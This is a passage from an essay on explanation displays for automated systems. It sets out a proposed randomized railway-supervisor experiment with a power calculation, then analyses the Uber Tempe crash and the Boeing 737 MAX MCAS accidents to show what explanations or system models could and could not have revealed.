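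The invented train shows what the experiment would need. The participants would be qualified railway supervisors, each overseeing several simulated trains. After a train stops for an obstacle, the system advises them to let it proceed or to hold it, and they have 30 seconds to decide. All of them see the camera picture and the advice. Chance assigns each supervisor to one of four displays:

| | No system message | System message |
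|---|---|---|
| **No heat map** | Picture and advice | Adds the fault, the lost function and the safe speed |
| **Heat map** | Adds the regions that most affected the detector's score | Adds both |

The choice of test cases matters as much as the design of the displays. The advice should be right in most cases, because people treat a system that is often wrong differently from one they have learned to rely on. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) used an imperfect but highly reliable aid in a simulated collision-avoidance task. The wrong advice should come from two kinds of fault. In one, a component reports a problem, such as glare in camera 2, but the system still advises proceeding. In the other, every component reports that it is healthy, and the detector misses a person but outputs high confidence.

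The system message should help with the first kind of fault, because the fault and its consequences are in the model. It should not help with the second kind and might make things worse, since a display with no warnings could reassure the supervisor. The heat map has a small chance of helping with the second kind, for example if it is bright on the ballast and dark where a person is standing. An experiment that mixed the two kinds of fault could find no average difference between the displays even if each had a large effect.

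A third set of cases should pair a reported fault that doesn't matter with correct advice to proceed. For example, if camera 2 has glare but the train will move at walking pace to the next platform, camera 1 is enough. Without such cases, supervisors who hold the train at every warning would look very safe in the experiment, even though holding trains that often would severely disrupt service.

The main outcome should be the share of wrong advice to proceed that supervisors accept, measured separately for reported and unreported faults. The experiment should also measure how much correct advice they reject and how long they take.

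Another control would show whether supervisors respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test in which researchers shuffled the links between inputs and their contributions, then showed clinicians the resulting faulty explanations without warning. The railway version would give some supervisors a heat map from a different picture or a message about the wrong camera. If they accepted just as much advice with these as with the correct explanations, the content would not be affecting how much advice they accept.

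Suppose supervisors accept 20% of wrong advice after a reported fault without the system message and 10% with it. An 80% chance of detecting this difference takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] / 0.1² ≈ 196

such decisions with the message and 196 without. That assumes the decisions are independent, but one supervisor's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each supervisor faces four of these cases and the correlation between their decisions is 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 314 on each side. This means about 79 supervisors with the message and 79 without. The same people can test the heat map, because half of each group would see one.

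Recruiting nearly 160 supervisors would be difficult but possible. That is about four times the number of physicians in the intensive care simulation, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* divided 101 physicians among four groups to compare explanation formats. Letting every supervisor try all four displays, as the MAHALO controllers did, would take fewer people, but a supervisor who learns from the system message that glare shortens the detection range will still know this when using a display without the message.

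## Accidents and systems in service

Researchers choose the faults in an experiment, but accidents usually involve faults that engineers missed or underestimated. Investigators can often reconstruct what information was missing, who needed it and when, but they can't rerun the accident with a better display or system model. Any claim that such a tool would have prevented the accident is therefore a counterfactual judgement.

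### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

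The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and at that speed the car could have stopped in about 2.1 seconds, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
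| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The changing labels disrupted path prediction because the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. After each change, the system therefore no longer used the evidence that the woman was moving steadily towards the car's lane. When a label lasted long enough for the system to record a new series of positions, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its own lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

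The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator could take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

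A rough calculation suggests that removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began, and the software limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared per second. If braking had started at once, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour. Both speeds ignore any lag in the brakes. The system's best chance to stop was in the four seconds before it detected the emergency.

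The operator was looking down for most of that time. Her phone was streaming a video, and she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators, although research has consistently found that people are bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

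### Who could have used an explanation in Tempe

The operator needed only to look at the road, so a heat map would not have helped her. A sound when the system first classified something as an "unknown object" might have made her look up in time. Whether it would have depends on how often the system relabelled harmless objects on ordinary trips, since operators learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

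Uber's developers needed different information, and needed it months earlier. An explanation method might have shown them why the classifier, presumably a learned model, kept switching between labeling the woman a vehicle and a bicycle. But engineers had written the rule that discarded her earlier positions, and other engineers could read it. The developers needed to see what would happen when that rule was combined with an unstable classifier.

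An analyst could have used a system model to trace this sequence: the label changes, the position history disappears, the speed becomes unknown, the predicted path becomes stationary, and the car doesn't brake. This is also a counterfactual judgement, and it assumes that the analyst would have entered "label keeps changing" as a fault, when a wrong or missing label is the more obvious choice.

The case for linking the hazard to the software is stronger. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. If one system model had contained both the training scenarios and the software functions, a search for hazards without a matching function could have revealed the gap.

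Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. In Volvo's simulations with the factory braking on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's revised software also avoided the collision in the company's own simulation. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors. The simulations tested better detection, prediction and braking, so they are not evidence that explanations would have prevented the crash.

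### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents involved no learned model, and they show that software with readable rules can still endanger a vital function. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

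MCAS followed a short set of rules. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

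NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed these assumptions.

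Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, because it wanted to test the response "regardless of underlying cause". In the accidents, the sensor fault also triggered the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to make sense of these warnings while also dealing with the stabiliser movement, which was the only symptom the test pilots faced.

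The rating determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. According to The SCSC Newsletter, a British publication on safety-critical systems, the resulting assurance level did not require a detailed analysis of component failures, so nobody considered a failed sensor or repeated activation. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian accident report as also finding that the "major" rating did not require more rigorous analysis. The reasoning was circular, because the rating was supported by tests that left out the sensor fault and also meant that nobody had to analyse that fault.

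Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, DW reports. One assumption was that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings.

### What a linked system model could have exposed

*A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) claims that its modelling method would have immediately flagged a problem, because the software accepted data from only one of two sensors. This is plausible, since a search for functions that depend on a single sensor would have found MCAS. But the search might also have returned many harmless cases, and an engineer in 2016 would not have known which case mattered.

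*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) analyses how robust the original MCAS was to sensor faults and attacks, using a simplified model that omits the physics of flight. Such an analysis doesn't need a complete model of the aircraft. Proving that MCAS as a whole behaves correctly would be much harder and would require advances in verification methods.

A linked model would probably have been most useful for planning the simulator tests. Engineers could have traced a false reading through the links to every function that used it, found MCAS, the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts, and given test pilots all of these at once. This too is uncertain, because Boeing's engineers started from the moving stabiliser and might have done the same with a better model.

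The links could also have flagged a design change. Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speeds to 2.5 degrees, four times the original limit. The SCSC Newsletter says that no further hazard-based simulator tests followed, while NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. If NTSB's account is right, flagging the change for reassessment would have achieved little, because the reassessment also left out the sensor fault.

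Finding the mistake in Boeing's assumption would have required tests in which pilots faced the full set of symptoms, because no system model could have been used to predict how pilots would react to several alerts.

Adding the second sensor would not have settled the design either. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) points out that engineers first have to decide which failure they want to prevent. Suppose each sensor independently reads far too high on one flight in 10,000 and far too low equally often.

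| MCAS acts when | Acts wrongly | Fails to act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reads high | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Both sensors read high | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |

The first design suits a system whose main purpose is to prevent stalls, and the second suits one whose main danger is activating when it is not needed. A system model can represent both designs equally well.

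### What the pilots needed to know

The Ethiopian crew reported a "flight control problem" to air traffic control, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and the Lion Air crew had reported flight control and altitude problems. Both crews described symptoms, but within seconds they needed to know the common cause and the most urgent action, perhaps from a message such as "Left angle-of-attack sensor unreliable. Switch off stabiliser trim."

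Engineers could build such a message from a system model and live sensor data. A feature attribution would add almost nothing, because the rules already made clear which input had activated MCAS. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots find the highest-priority action. It cited a similar problem on Air France flight 447 in 2009, where successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes quickly. The recommendation is sensible, but it does not show that such a tool works. A more informative display increased workload for the Army aviators in the simulator experiment.

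The Ethiopian flight suggests that a correct diagnosis may not be enough to save an aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure to describe the effects of a false sensor reading. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that disconnect the stabiliser motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data suggest that the motor was back on shortly before the crash, and another automatic nose-down movement followed. By contrast, a different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, disconnected the motor and landed safely.

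### Approval and service records

Unlike MCAS, Uber's driving system had not been through formal certification. When the NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash in 2019, the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and developers could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing a car with a person inside. The use of a learned component on a public road therefore does not show that an authority has approved it for a vital function.

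A record of service without serious accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if all those trips had been autonomous and free of pedestrian collisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of such a collision would have been 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000 trips.

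### Why accident reports cannot measure the benefit of explanations

Investigators can establish a cause from a single accident, but measuring the benefit of explanations requires comparing accident rates with and without them. Suppose ten railway accident reports describe two trains with an explanation display and eight without. If half of all trains have the display, those trains crash a quarter as often as the others. If only a tenth have it, they crash more than twice as often. Investigators can't tell which is true from the reports alone, because the reports leave out the trains that didn't crash.

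When an explanation helps prevent an accident, there may be no report of it. The earlier Lion Air flight landed safely and became important evidence only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Comparing accident rates before and after a change is also unreliable. Uber changed its software, put a second operator back in each car, started monitoring operators' attention and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. A later fall in its crash rate would not show how much each change had contributed.

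A railroad could get a better answer by randomly assigning supervisors' shifts to displays with or without explanations. It would need to record the picture, the advice, the explanation shown, the supervisor's decision, and whether the track was actually clear. Collisions are too rare to use as the outcome. If they occurred once in 400,000 operating hours and explanations halved the rate, detecting the difference would take about 19 million hours with each display.

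Wrong decisions to let a train proceed would be a more practical measure. Suppose supervisors make two such mistakes per 1,000 stops without explanations and one with them. If the decisions are independent, a study would need about 23,500 stops, or 1,200 shifts of 20 stops, with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The railroad could count the mistakes without putting anyone at risk if an independent check of the track caught them before any train moved.
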